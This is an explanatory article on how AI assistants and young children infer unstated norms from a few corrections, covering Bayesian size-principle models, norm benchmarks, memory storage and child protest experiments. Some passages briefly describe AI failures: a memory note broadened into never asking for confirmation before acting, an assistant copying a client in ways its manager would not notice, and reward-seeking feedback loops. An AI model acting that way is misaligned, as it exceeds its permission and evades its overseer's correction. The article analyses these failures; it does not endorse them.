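# Can AI systems infer unstated norms from a few corrections, as children do?

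## What it means to infer a norm from a few corrections

A norm is a shared expectation about what people in a group may or must do, which the group enforces through disapproval or other sanctions. Most norms are unwritten, and members might struggle to list them, yet newcomers pick them up. Children do so early, and one demonstration or a couple of reprimands can be enough for a child to act as if a rule were in force. Sometimes the child then applies the rule where no adult would.

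AI assistants now face the same task. Companies build them on language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to produce more of it and that increasingly take actions on a computer. People use these assistants to draft emails, edit code and plan trips, often in workplaces with their own rules. No complete list of those rules exists to give the assistant. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the assistant's position to that of a worker on their first day in a care home. The worker has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when they may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks, mostly by watching others and noticing who gets reprimanded.

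### Norms, habits and sanctions

Norms depend on people's expectations about others, so a behavior can be common without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does but would keep doing whether or not they expected others to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. On her account, people comply with a norm when they are willing to conform provided that others do, and they believe that others both conform and approve.

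This makes norms hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose everyone on a team signs emails with "Best". An observer cannot tell whether this is a habit or a norm until a newcomer signs with "Cheers" and either nobody minds or someone takes the newcomer aside. A norm can also be in force where nobody visibly follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites fieldwork among the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch.

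The same difficulty arises with groups of AI agents. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had twelve agents decide each round how much to pay into a common pot. Contributions in such a game can settle at a steady level through imitation, strategic calculation or shared expectations, and the totals look alike in each case. So the researchers asked each agent after every round what it considered typical and what it considered acceptable. By the end, the agents agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. Asking these questions also raised contributions in all four families of models.

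An organizational norm is a norm of a particular workplace or team, often unwritten and often arbitrary to an outsider. Arbitrary norms are useful for testing inference because a model that follows a sensible one, such as leaving confidential figures out of a public email, may have inferred nothing about the office, since its training text is full of that advice. Li and colleagues therefore use rules that make little sense outside their simulated communities, such as queueing in a zigzag. They define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions.

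A sanction is any unwelcome consequence or sign of disapproval that follows a violation, with or without words. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that people typically enforce norms through silence, avoidance, withdrawn cooperation or exclusion, none of which identifies the rule. A correction is more specific because it signals that a particular act was wrong, or that the person should have done it differently, with or without a reason. But even a correction rarely comes with its scope, the set of people, situations and times to which a norm or instruction applies, so the learner has to work that out.

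Much of the evidence on AI assistants concerns a single user's preferences, which no group enforces, and this limits what it can show about norms. But an assistant learning preferences faces much the same problem of working out how widely a correction applies. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *TellOnce* that some corrections of coding assistants express general expectations while others hold only for one project or situation.

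### Two corrections and a third email

Suppose an AI assistant sends emails for a project manager and copies the client by default. On Monday it drafts an email to the finance team about prices for a client called Arden, with Arden copied. The manager replies, "Don't copy the client on this." On Wednesday it drafts another email about Arden's prices and gets the same reply. Arden has not yet signed a contract.

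On Thursday the assistant has to write a third email. At least six rules fit both corrections. The table applies each rule to three emails that could plausibly come next.

| Rule that fits both corrections | Final delivery schedule for Arden, contract still unsigned | Final price list for Brook, a client with a signed contract | Draft prices for Arden, after Arden has signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never copy Arden | leave off | copy | leave off |
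| Never copy any client | leave off | leave off | leave off |
| Never copy a client on prices | copy | leave off | leave off |
| Never copy a client on a draft | copy | copy | leave off |
| Never copy a client who has yet to sign a contract | leave off | copy | copy |
| The manager meant those two emails only | copy | copy | copy |

No two rows are alike, so the right answers to these three emails would settle which of the six rules is in force. More corrections of the kind the assistant has already had would not settle it. Another "don't copy the client" on another draft about Arden's prices would eliminate only the last row, though it might change how likely the other rules are. Under the size principle, the narrowest rule that fits gains support with each example, provided the examples are drawn from the cases that rule covers.

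Suppose the office's actual norm is not to copy clients on emails until they sign, because a client once mistook a draft figure for an offer. An assistant that inferred "never copy any client" would correctly leave Arden off the delivery schedule, but would also wrongly leave Brook off a price list. Applying a norm or correction outside its scope in this way is called overgeneralization. An assistant that thought the manager meant only those two emails would wrongly copy Arden on the delivery schedule. This is undergeneralization, a failure to apply a norm or correction to new cases within its scope.

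A learner can make both errors at once, so making fewer of one does not necessarily mean making more of the other. The rule about prices fits both corrections but gets all three later emails wrong, one by undergeneralization and two by overgeneralization. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define overgeneralization by comparing the situations in which a learned behaviour is warranted, *S*, with those in which the agent acts on it, *A*. Overgeneralization occurs when some situation lies in *A* but not in *S*, written *A* \ *S* ≠ ∅. Undergeneralization is the reverse, *S* \ *A* ≠ ∅, and both conditions can hold at once.

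Which error does more harm depends on the norm. Leaving Brook off a price list means somebody has to forward a message, while copying Arden on an internal discussion could lose the contract. With stored personal preferences, the opposite error is often worse. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) note in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* that a missed preference only makes a reply less helpful, whereas a misapplied one can expose sensitive material to people the user never meant to reach.

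Tests of whether a model has learned the scope of a norm are most informative near the boundary of that scope. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) sorts requests by their distance from an instruction. If the instruction is to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation, a request for a basic queue in Python is in scope, and a question about when the Haitian revolution began is out of scope. A question about whether Python or Julia, another programming language, is more popular for language processing is what the paper calls near-scope, because it shares vocabulary with the instruction but calls for an ordinary answer. Almost any model would do well on a test whose out-of-scope questions were all as unrelated to the instruction as the one about Haiti.

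### Inferring a norm, following it and judging where it stops

Suppose the assistant does copy Arden on the delivery schedule. It may never have worked out the rule. It may have worked it out, and even written it into its plan, but then filled in the copy line as usual. Or it may have known the rule but misjudged whether it covers a delivery schedule. These failures need different remedies, but anyone who scores only the finished email will count them as the same mistake.

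One way to isolate the first ability, inferring the norm, is to tell the model the norm and measure how much its performance improves. In NormGym, a newcomer agent moves around a simulated café or shop, sees which moves draw a public penalty, and later has to finish an errand there without committing a violation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of test episodes. When Li and colleagues told it the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. Failure to infer the norm therefore accounted for most of the shortfall, and about nine percentage points remained after the model was told the norm.

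In other settings, the main difficulty can be following a norm that is already known. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 checks drawn from users' real corrections of coding agents. With no rules in view, the models met 31.6% of the checks. With the full set of rules in plain language, they met only 55.0%, even though they no longer had to infer any rule from a correction. An agent might acknowledge the correction or repeat the rule in its plan, then hand in work that broke the rule.

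A model can also identify where a norm stops when asked directly, yet ignore that limit while doing a task. Jang and colleagues gave models a user's stored preferences along with a task and asked which preferences applied. On one benchmark, Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that did not belong. When asked to write the response, the same model used those preferences anyway, scoring 9.44 on a leakage scale from 1 to 10. Similar models showed the same pattern. The researchers could still recover the right answer from internal activity while the models had a response to write, so the failure was in deciding which preferences to use. Asking an assistant about a rule is therefore a poor substitute for observing its work. The study tested only fairly small models with public weights, so it is unclear how far the gap extends to the strongest systems.

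### Where a language model holds a correction

By default, a language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so what happens to a correction depends on where the assistant or its operators store it. The three possible places are the current input, a memory note and the model's weights, which *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory research (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), calls working memory, external memory and parametric memory.

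The current input is everything the model can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any attached documents. A model can adapt to this material without being changed itself, which researchers call in-context learning. A correction from ten minutes ago is still there word for word, along with the email that prompted it. But the input has a limited length, models tend to neglect the middle of it, and it is lost when the session ends unless it is stored elsewhere. The typical error is that the model stops following a correction during a long task.

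A memory note is text that an assistant writes in one session and that its software loads into the input of later ones. If the assistant writes "don't copy clients", the note omits the prices, the draft and the unsigned contract, and no later session can recover them from it. *The Memory Trap* describes a similar case, in which a user says "go ahead, no need to check with me" during a routine clean-up and the note becomes "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". Liang and colleagues distinguish this error, where the note is broader than the interaction behind it, from the case where the note keeps its proper limits but the assistant oversteps them when it acts.

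A model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Fine-tuning, or further training, can build a correction into the weights, so it does not have to be repeated. But nobody can read the rule in the weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes such memory as hard to audit, hard to delete from and expensive to update, and gives these problems as the reason most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect. *Route to Remember* (2026), a study of user memory held in weights, found that it worked well for recent material but faded as facts aged, and that the model could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. Fine-tuning on a correction also risks overgeneralization, which Stephan and colleagues found both when they placed a piece of feedback in the input and when they trained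 the model on it with existing methods.

Success in one of these places is weak evidence of success in another. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same statements about invented celebrities either in its input or through ordinary fine-tuning. The model could nearly always work backwards from a description to the name when the statements were in its input, but almost never after fine-tuning on statements that ran from name to description. These were facts rather than norms, the model is now old, and fine-tuning did somewhat better when the facts belonged to a larger coherent structure. Even so, the model generalized very differently from the same information depending on how it was given, and there is no obvious reason to expect corrections to be different.

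### Three readings of "as children do"

Whether AI systems can infer norms from a few corrections "as children do" depends on what is being compared. It could be speed, meaning how many corrections or demonstrations the learner needs before it handles new cases properly. That number is hard to measure because a four-year-old has already spent years among other people, and a language model has already been trained on more text than anyone could read. If the model follows an office rule correctly after a few corrections, it may have recognized the rule from its training instead of inferring it, so arbitrary norms make a cleaner test.

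On a stricter reading, AI systems must infer norms by the same process as children. Equal scores would not show this, because different processes can produce the same behavior, much as a team's email habits do not reveal its norms. Researchers can instead vary the evidence and see whether children and models respond to the same changes. They can vary who disapproves, whether someone else does the same thing without objection, and whether the learner or another person is reprimanded.

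Children and AI systems could also be compared by their mistakes. Children overextend rules, and they over-imitate, copying actions that are visibly unnecessary for the goal. Wynn and colleagues cite research that attributes over-imitation to norm learning: children copy the unnecessary step because they think it is how things are supposed to be done, and they copy less when copying has a downside. A model that copies unnecessary steps could be doing so for a similar reason, or it could be reproducing whatever pattern is in its input. One instance of copying would not distinguish these explanations, but testing whether the model copies less when copying has a greater downside might.

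An employer choosing an assistant will care mostly about speed and mistakes. The process matters less directly, because if a model reaches the same answers as a child by a different process, its record on tested cases is a weaker guide to how it will do on untested ones.

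## Theory: why a few corrections can be enough

An assistant told "Don't copy the client on this" has one example of an email that broke a rule and no examples of emails that would have been fine. Children are usually in the same position. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) cite research showing that young children rarely get explicit instruction about moral rules, and that when they do, it is mostly "no!" or "don't!". They argue that any explanation of how people learn a norm's scope must account for learning from one or a few examples without explicit negative evidence, meaning statements about where the rule does not apply. A correction counts as a positive example here because it identifies a case that the rule covers.

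The mathematics comes from research on how children learn words, where the same problem arises. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a child who hears someone call a Dalmatian named Max a "dog". The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, Max alone, anything spotted, or every dog except Labradors. Yet two- and three-year-olds often get roughly the right meaning after a few examples.

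Suppose someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep", and then calls three more Dalmatians feps. "Fep" now seems much more likely to mean Dalmatian, because if it meant any dog, four Dalmatians in a row would be what Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence. An older theory held that learners strike out the meanings that conflict with what they hear. That doesn't explain this inference, because the last three examples rule out neither "dog" nor "animal".

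### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Bayes' rule turns this intuition into a calculation. Let h be a candidate rule and X the n examples so far. Then

p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the candidate rules h′. The prior, p(h), is how probable the learner considered the rule before seeing any examples. The likelihood, p(X | h), is how probable these examples would be if that rule were in force. The posterior, p(h | X), is how probable the rule is once the learner has taken the examples into account.

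Xu and Tenenbaum assume that each example is an independent random draw from the cases the rule covers. If the rule covers |h| cases, each has a 1/|h| chance of coming up, so a particular series of n examples has a probability of (1/|h|)^n. A rule that fails to cover even one of the examples gets a likelihood of zero. For the rules that remain,

p(h | X) ∝ p(h) (1/|h|)^n

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the size principle. A broad rule spreads its probability over many cases and so gives less to the ones that actually turned up, and the disadvantage multiplies with every example.

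The philosopher Joshua May illustrates the principle with dice in his 2023 *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times without getting more than a five. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to have done so as the ten-sided one, since (10/6)^12 is roughly 460.

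A learner can act on these probabilities without settling on a single rule. The probability that a new case breaks the rule is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the candidate rules it would break. So an assistant deciding whether to copy Arden on the delivery schedule can add up the probabilities of the rules under which Arden should be left off. It may have little doubt about whether to copy Arden even if it is unsure which rule is in force.

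### An island with two groups

Partington and colleagues applied the size principle to norms using an imaginary island inhabited by 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles. In each group, 35% wear a ribbon (7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles). A video highlights four ribbon-wearers from the same group, and the learner hears that each of them is breaking a rule. The rule might forbid ribbons only for that group or for everyone on the island.

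Suppose all four are Glerks. If the rule covers only Glerks, there are 7 rule-breakers, and each has a 1/7 chance of being the one in the example. If it covers everyone, each of the 35 rule-breakers has a 1/35 chance. Each example is therefore 35/7 = 5 times as probable under the narrow rule, and four examples favor it by 5^4 = 625 to 1. If all four are Hibbles, the ratio is only 35/28 = 1.25, and four examples favor the Hibbles-only rule by about 2.4 to 1.

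The table converts these odds into probabilities for a learner who began by considering the two rules equally likely.

| Number of examples | Odds for the narrow rule, all Glerks | Its probability | Odds for the narrow rule, all Hibbles | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 83.3% | 1.25 to 1 | 55.6% |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 96.2% | 1.56 to 1 | 61.0% |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 99.2% | 1.95 to 1 | 66.1% |
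| 4 | 625 to 1 | 99.8% | 2.44 to 1 | 70.9% |

With Glerks, three examples are enough to take the learner past 99%. With Hibbles it would take 21. So there is no general answer to how many corrections are enough, because it depends on how much narrower one candidate rule is than its rivals. (The formula allows the same person to come up twice. For four different people, the odds would be 1,496 to 1 and about 2.6 to 1, which makes little practical difference.)

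### Where the examples come from

All of this assumes that the four people are a random sample of everyone who is breaking the rule. Suppose a warden patrols only the Glerks' end of the island, stops four people in ribbons and tells each of them that they are breaking the rule. The warden would have said the same thing whether the rule covered only Glerks or everyone. Both rules therefore have a likelihood of 1, and the probability of the narrow rule stays at 50%, however many Glerks the warden stops. The learner no longer has a reason to prefer narrow rules and can only eliminate rules that conflict with an example.

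Even a small suspicion that this is happening makes the examples much weaker evidence for the narrow rule. Suppose the learner gives the warden story a one-in-ten chance, whichever rule is in force. The probability of the four Glerks is still (1/7)^4 under the narrow rule, but under the island-wide rule it becomes 0.9 × (1/35)^4 + 0.1 × (1/7)^4. The odds fall from 625 to 1 to just under 10 to 1, and further Glerks can never raise them above 10 to 1.

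Corrections at work are often more like the warden's, because they start with the learner's own mistakes. The manager objected to two emails about Arden's draft prices because those were the emails the assistant had written. Both concerned Arden because of what the assistant was working on that week, so the overlap is little evidence about the rule. An assistant that applied the size principle anyway would tend to read the rule too narrowly. A narrow reading would be better supported if the manager had picked two emails at random from a year of bad ones and both had been about Arden.

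When a learner is corrected on its own acts, the acts that draw no correction are evidence too. Suppose the manager objects to four out of five violations. If the assistant copies Brook on a price list and the manager doesn't object, the probability of that silence is 1 if copying Brook was fine and 1/5 if it wasn't, so the silence favors "fine" by 5 to 1. This holds only if the manager read the email. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two learning algorithms that interpret feedback in light of the trainer's strategy, because some trainers also use a lack of feedback as a signal.

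A teacher may also choose examples to be as informative as possible, which lets learners draw conclusions about cases that nobody mentions. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that adults who learned only prohibitions inferred that anything else was allowed, while adults who learned only permissions inferred that anything else was forbidden. This makes sense if the teacher is knowledgeable and helpful, because someone who wanted to forbid nearly everything would save time by listing only what is allowed. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults and a story about mice on a farm with four barns. Participants who read that mice must not visit the red or yellow barn rated the permissibility of visiting the green barn at 5.74 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. Those who read that mice were allowed to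 visit the red and yellow barns gave it an average of 1.93.

By the same logic, "don't copy Arden on drafts" suggests other emails to Arden are fine, whereas "you can copy Arden on schedules" suggests they are not. However, in *Unspoken Rules*, people who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, though less so when the act could cause harm.

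### What learners expect rules to be like

Without a sensible prior, the size principle would stop a learner from generalizing. If every conceivable set of cases had the same prior, the learner would always choose the set containing exactly the examples seen so far, which Xu and Tenenbaum describe as "a hypothesis that calls for no generalization at all". Among the six rules for the assistant's emails, this is the one in the last row, under which the manager meant only those two emails. It covers two cases, so under random sampling it beats every other rule unless the assistant already knows that managers rarely make rules about two particular emails.

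In the island example, a strong prior can reverse which rule is more probable. If a learner starts out thinking that an island-wide rule is 100 times as probable as a rule for one group, the narrow rule would still be favored by 6.25 to 1 after four Glerks, but the island-wide rule would be favored by about 41 to 1 after four Hibbles. Partington and colleagues concluded that people have a prior in favor of inclusive rules, because both adults and children extended the rule to the other group more often than equal priors would predict.

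Nichols and various colleagues have also studied whether people take a rule to forbid only causing an outcome or also allowing it. Cases of causing an outcome are a subset of cases of either causing or allowing it. If every example is a case of causing, the size principle therefore favors the narrower rule, as Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about this work, participants who saw only examples of someone's action causing an outcome extended the rule to similar actions but not to failures to prevent that outcome. They treated failures to act as violations only when the examples had included some.

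The size principle may not be the whole explanation, because a single violation was enough to produce the narrow reading. One example can favor the narrower rule only by the ratio of the two rules' sizes, which may be modest. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have learned from experience that most rules are about acts, though a bias toward such rules could instead be innate. They call a learned belief about rules in general an overhypothesis, and it would act as the prior for each new rule.

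To test this, Ayars and Nichols taught adults three rules and then gave them a new one to learn. For some participants, the three rules forbade both producing an outcome and allowing it. For the others, they forbade only producing it. Those who had learned the broader rules were more likely to think that the new rule also covered allowing. In another study, three such rules had more effect than one. In a third, participants who learned laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. So experience with other rules can shift the prior within a single experiment. This makes a learned bias plausible, but it does not show that people had learned the bias they arrived with. If the same holds in offices, a newcomer's tenth correction should be easier to interpret than the first, because the newcomer can use the first nine to learn what sort of rules the office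 tends to have.

May objects that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning should explain how people learn these broad rules as fully as it explains the narrow ones. The blog post raises a different problem, which is that sticking close to the examples makes sense for an arbitrary rule, but people can also ask what a rule is for and extend it to whatever serves that purpose. An assistant that knew a client had once mistaken a draft figure for an offer would have good reason to suspect that the rule concerned clients who had not signed. A Bayesian learner could use that incident as evidence, but it would then be inferring the rule mostly from the incident, and two corrections alone would leave the assistant guessing.

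### Corrections as messages

So far we have treated a correction as evidence about a rule. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special* that psychologists have often assumed instead that people learn from praise and punishment through the same mechanisms as from any other good or bad outcome. On that view, a reprimand is an unpleasant outcome, and the learner changes its behavior to avoid another.

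Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, formalized both kinds of learner. One of them maximizes reward. For this learner, the value of an action a in a situation s is

Q(s, a) = f + γ × (the most feedback it can expect afterwards)

where f is the teacher's immediate feedback, positive or negative, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later feedback. The other learner treats feedback as a signal of what the teacher wants. If π* is the behavior that the teacher has in mind, then

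P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

where Π means multiplying together the probabilities of each piece of feedback. This is Bayes' rule again, with possible target behaviors in place of candidate rules.

The two learners can respond very differently to the same feedback. Ho and colleagues imagine a dog named Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. If Fido takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", he ends up indoors. If he only wants biscuits, he does better by stepping back and then forward again, earning another biscuit each time and never going in. An owner who thought of biscuits as incentives would prevent this by giving them only at the door, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

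In three sets of experiments, participants trained virtual dogs. They first gave feedback on individual actions, then taught a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over time, and finally taught learning algorithms that either maximized reward or treated feedback as a signal. People showed a strong bias toward using feedback as a signal, even though this can create loops of actions that a reward-maximizer would repeat to collect more reward. Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expected a punishment with a clear message but no loss to the offender to work as well as one that imposed a loss.

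A learner that treats such a correction only as a penalty therefore misses much of the information the teacher put into it. An assistant trying to avoid the manager's complaints could stop copying anyone, or copy Arden in some way the manager would not notice. The simplest such learner also has to learn about each kind of email separately, because a penalty lowers only the value of the act that drew it. A more sophisticated one could work out which acts bring penalties and generalize. But it would be learning when the manager objects rather than what the manager wants, and the manager can't object to something without noticing it.

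Penalties may still have a role in human learning. Nichols argues in his book *Rational Rules* that children learn rules mostly by being told them. May accepts much of this but warns against treating being told and learning from consequences as mutually exclusive. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions, so a child may learn that white lies are acceptable partly by noticing that nobody gets punished for them.

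### Learning norms by watching a community

A newcomer can learn a norm before anyone corrects them if others are already following it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn this way. The agents gather apples for reward in a small world adapted from Google DeepMind's Melting Pot simulator. The apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby or when the river is dirty.

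Candidate norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids a kind of action when it has a particular effect, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, agents in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 time steps.

Each learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. It then compares how likely each action would be with and without a given norm. Suppose an agent would take a nearby apple 90% of the time if no norm forbade it, and 5% of the time if one did. Seeing one agent walk past the apple favors the norm by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 to 1, and seeing three do so favors it by more than 850 to 1. Behavior that goes against an agent's own interest is therefore strong evidence of a norm,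 even if nobody is punished.

Twenty candidate norms already make more than a million combinations, and considering them all would be impractical, so the learners use an approximation. To decide what to do, they either follow every norm whose probability passes a threshold, or draw a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follow it for a while and draw again.

These agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than model-free learners, which adjust their habits in response to sanctions without representing any rules. The norms also persisted as novices replaced experienced agents, and groups whose members started with different beliefs could converge on shared norms. This is good evidence that Bayesian norm learning can work in a fairly complicated environment. The comparison with model-free learning is somewhat lopsided, though, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave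 their agents a language for expressing candidate rules, a reasonably accurate model of the world and a full view of what everyone did. The agents also assume that everyone else knows the norms, which can be false, particularly when everyone is still learning. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept this assumption because it spares each agent from inferring what all the others believe.

### Testing the theory

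The theory describes what an ideal learner would conclude from its evidence. Xu and Tenenbaum say they are not trying to describe the psychological processes involved. The theory can also explain too much, because almost any single answer to the island problem fits it if the researcher chooses the prior after seeing the answer.

The theory makes firmer predictions about how answers should change with the evidence. Whatever prior a learner starts with, replacing four Hibbles with four Glerks should multiply the odds on the narrow rule by 256 (4^4), because ribbon-wearing Hibbles outnumber ribbon-wearing Glerks four to one. Partington and colleagues contrast this with accounts in which people automatically assume that a norm applies only within a group, so the group's size should make no difference. Adults' answers shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, but by much less than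 a factor of 256.

Theories of learning disagree about what additional examples should do. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) observe in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that the leading models of categorization and generalization make qualitatively different predictions, although the two tasks are closely related. In a model based on similarity, each new example typically makes similar cases more likely to belong to the category, whereas under the size principle, a new example can make a case just outside the observed range less likely to belong.

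The list of candidate rules matters at least as much as the formula. If both of the assistant's emails went to the finance team, a seventh rule, never to copy a client on anything sent to finance, would fit the two corrections as well as the other six do. A learner that never considered this rule could become 99% sure of a wrong one, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. This is a particular risk with organizational norms, which may depend on distinctions that no outsider would think to make.

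May suggests that AI could be used to test Nichols's account, since it might count against the account if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children face. Language models would be an imperfect test, though, because their success might come more from their prior from training than from the corrections.

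## Experiments on how quickly children infer a norm

Very young children cannot explain rules in interviews as older children can, so researchers have to judge from behavior whether a child thinks a norm applies. Imitation is weak evidence of this, because a child who copies an adult may think the action is the right way to do something, but may also just enjoy it or think it is what people usually do.

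In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) looked for protest from children as a sign that they had inferred a norm. A child watches an adult do something with unfamiliar objects and then gets a turn. A second experimenter then makes a hand puppet called Max do something different with the same objects. Observers later code the child's reactions from video. They count "It does not go like this!" as normative protest because it appeals to how people ought to play. Imperative protest, such as "Take the stick!", is weaker evidence because the child might just prefer the other action.

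Max's mistakes don't harm the child, so self-interest can't easily explain any objection. People may follow a norm only to avoid sanctions, but according to *The emergence of human prosociality*, an unaffected observer who enforces an arbitrary norm seems to care about the group's way of doing things for its own sake.

### A game called daxing

The first experiment tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. One game used a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a block, and two pieces of wood that fitted together into a bat. The adult pushed the block into the gutter with the bat and called this "daxing". The adult also tipped the board so the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. Max then announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

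In the control condition, the adult presented pushing and tipping as equally good options, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. He then tipped the board as before. A child who merely liked pushing blocks should have objected equally often in both conditions.

The three-year-olds used normative language more often when tipping was a mistake, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) reports that they did so in about 0.8 to 1 of the two games on average, going by the published graph. The two-year-olds showed no clear difference in normative language, but Rakoczy and colleagues found that they protested more at mistakes if imperatives were also counted.

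In a further experiment, every three-year-old learned and played the game, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building, having said beforehand either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. The children objected much more when he had said he would dax, and the effect was larger than before (a partial η², which runs from 0 to 1, of 0.49 against 0.32). Two-year-olds with a simpler game showed the same pattern, but only in their use of imperatives. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar result with three-year-olds, who watched a puppet do the same thing in two places, only one of which was for the game.

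So by age three, many children hold other players to a rule and know that it does not apply to someone who isn't playing. But the children in these experiments did not have to infer much, because the adult had named the game and, in the first experiment, shown which action was wrong.

The rules of a game may also not be norms at all. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* rejects the comparison between the two because a game's rules define the game. Someone who tips the board isn't daxing at all, whereas an assistant that copies the wrong client on an email has still sent an email. Brandl and colleagues reply that such rules also regulate how people behave once the game exists. The children did treat them that way, and some physically stopped the puppet. Still, a child might find it easier to spot a broken rule in a game than in an activity that continues even when a rule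 is broken.

### What a protest can and cannot show

Some children who did not protest may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to say so. Children who corrected Max's simple blunders in a warm-up, such as forgetting a tool he needed, also tended to protest more in the games (a correlation of 0.46). *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises* (Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello, 2017), a study of broken promises, left out 17 children who had corrected nothing in the warm-up. The eleven of them with test results together protested in only one of 33 trials. Leaving such children out makes the method more sensitive, but the results then describe the more outspoken children.

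Even a child who knows a rule and is willing to speak may not object when someone breaks it. Brandl and colleagues showed 37 children aged three to five a toy figure crossing a road at a red light. Almost all could answer questions about the traffic-light rule, but only five said anything about the violation, and only one of those used normative language. To check whether the puppet-show format had discouraged the children from protesting, the researchers acted out the daxing game with miniature figures for another 32 children. Fifteen protested in normative terms, roughly the rate in the original daxing study.

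Children can also use normative language for reasons unrelated to a norm. When the toy figure said it would cross the road but walked across the yard instead, which broke no traffic rule, 15 of the 37 children commented and six used normative terms. In the daxing game, Max likewise says he will dax and then doesn't. Brandl and colleagues also describe a study of Turkish toddlers in which the puppet wanted to play properly but couldn't because its hands were tied. The children protested normatively no less than when the puppet was unwilling, so some of what observers code as protest may be an attempt to help.

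The child may instead be defending the adult's authority. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing game, they noticed that many children looked to the experimenter first and stepped in only when the experimenter ignored them. Some evidence suggests that authority is not the whole explanation. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (2021), children of three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party and then heard someone endorse different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker described what people always do than when the speaker described a personal preference, whether the speaker was an adult or another child. However, they conformed to the norm only 28% of the time, and conforming to a norm differs from enforcing it on others.

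Children can protest about as often in two situations but for different reasons. In the promise study, a puppet kept all the stickers that a child had helped it get. Three-year-olds protested in 40% of trials when the puppet had promised to share and in 42% when it hadn't. Only children who had heard a promise mentioned one, in 17% of trials, while the others mostly complained about having no stickers.

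These problems make any single protest ambiguous. Comparing two conditions in which the puppet does the same thing gives much better evidence, provided that the conditions differ only in whether there is a norm to break. The daxing game doesn't meet this requirement because of Max's announcement.

### One demonstration and no mention of rules

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested 64 three-year-olds on four tasks each. In every task, an adult performed one action with odd objects, such as pushing a block across a board with a suction cup, without announcing it, naming it or saying it was how things should be done. The child then had a turn. Max then said only "Now I have that" and did something else.

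The researchers varied two things. In half the groups, the adult seemed to recognize the objects and performed the action as if it was something one does with them. In the others, the adult puzzled over the objects ("Huh, what's that?") and seemed to make the action up on the spot. Separately, the adult either used the child's name and made eye contact, or was a stranger who sat at another table and didn't look at anyone. Sixteen children saw each of the four combinations. The table shows how many protested in at least one task.

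| How the adult seemed to treat the action | Adult addressed the child | Adult ignored the child |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized it | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Invented it | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

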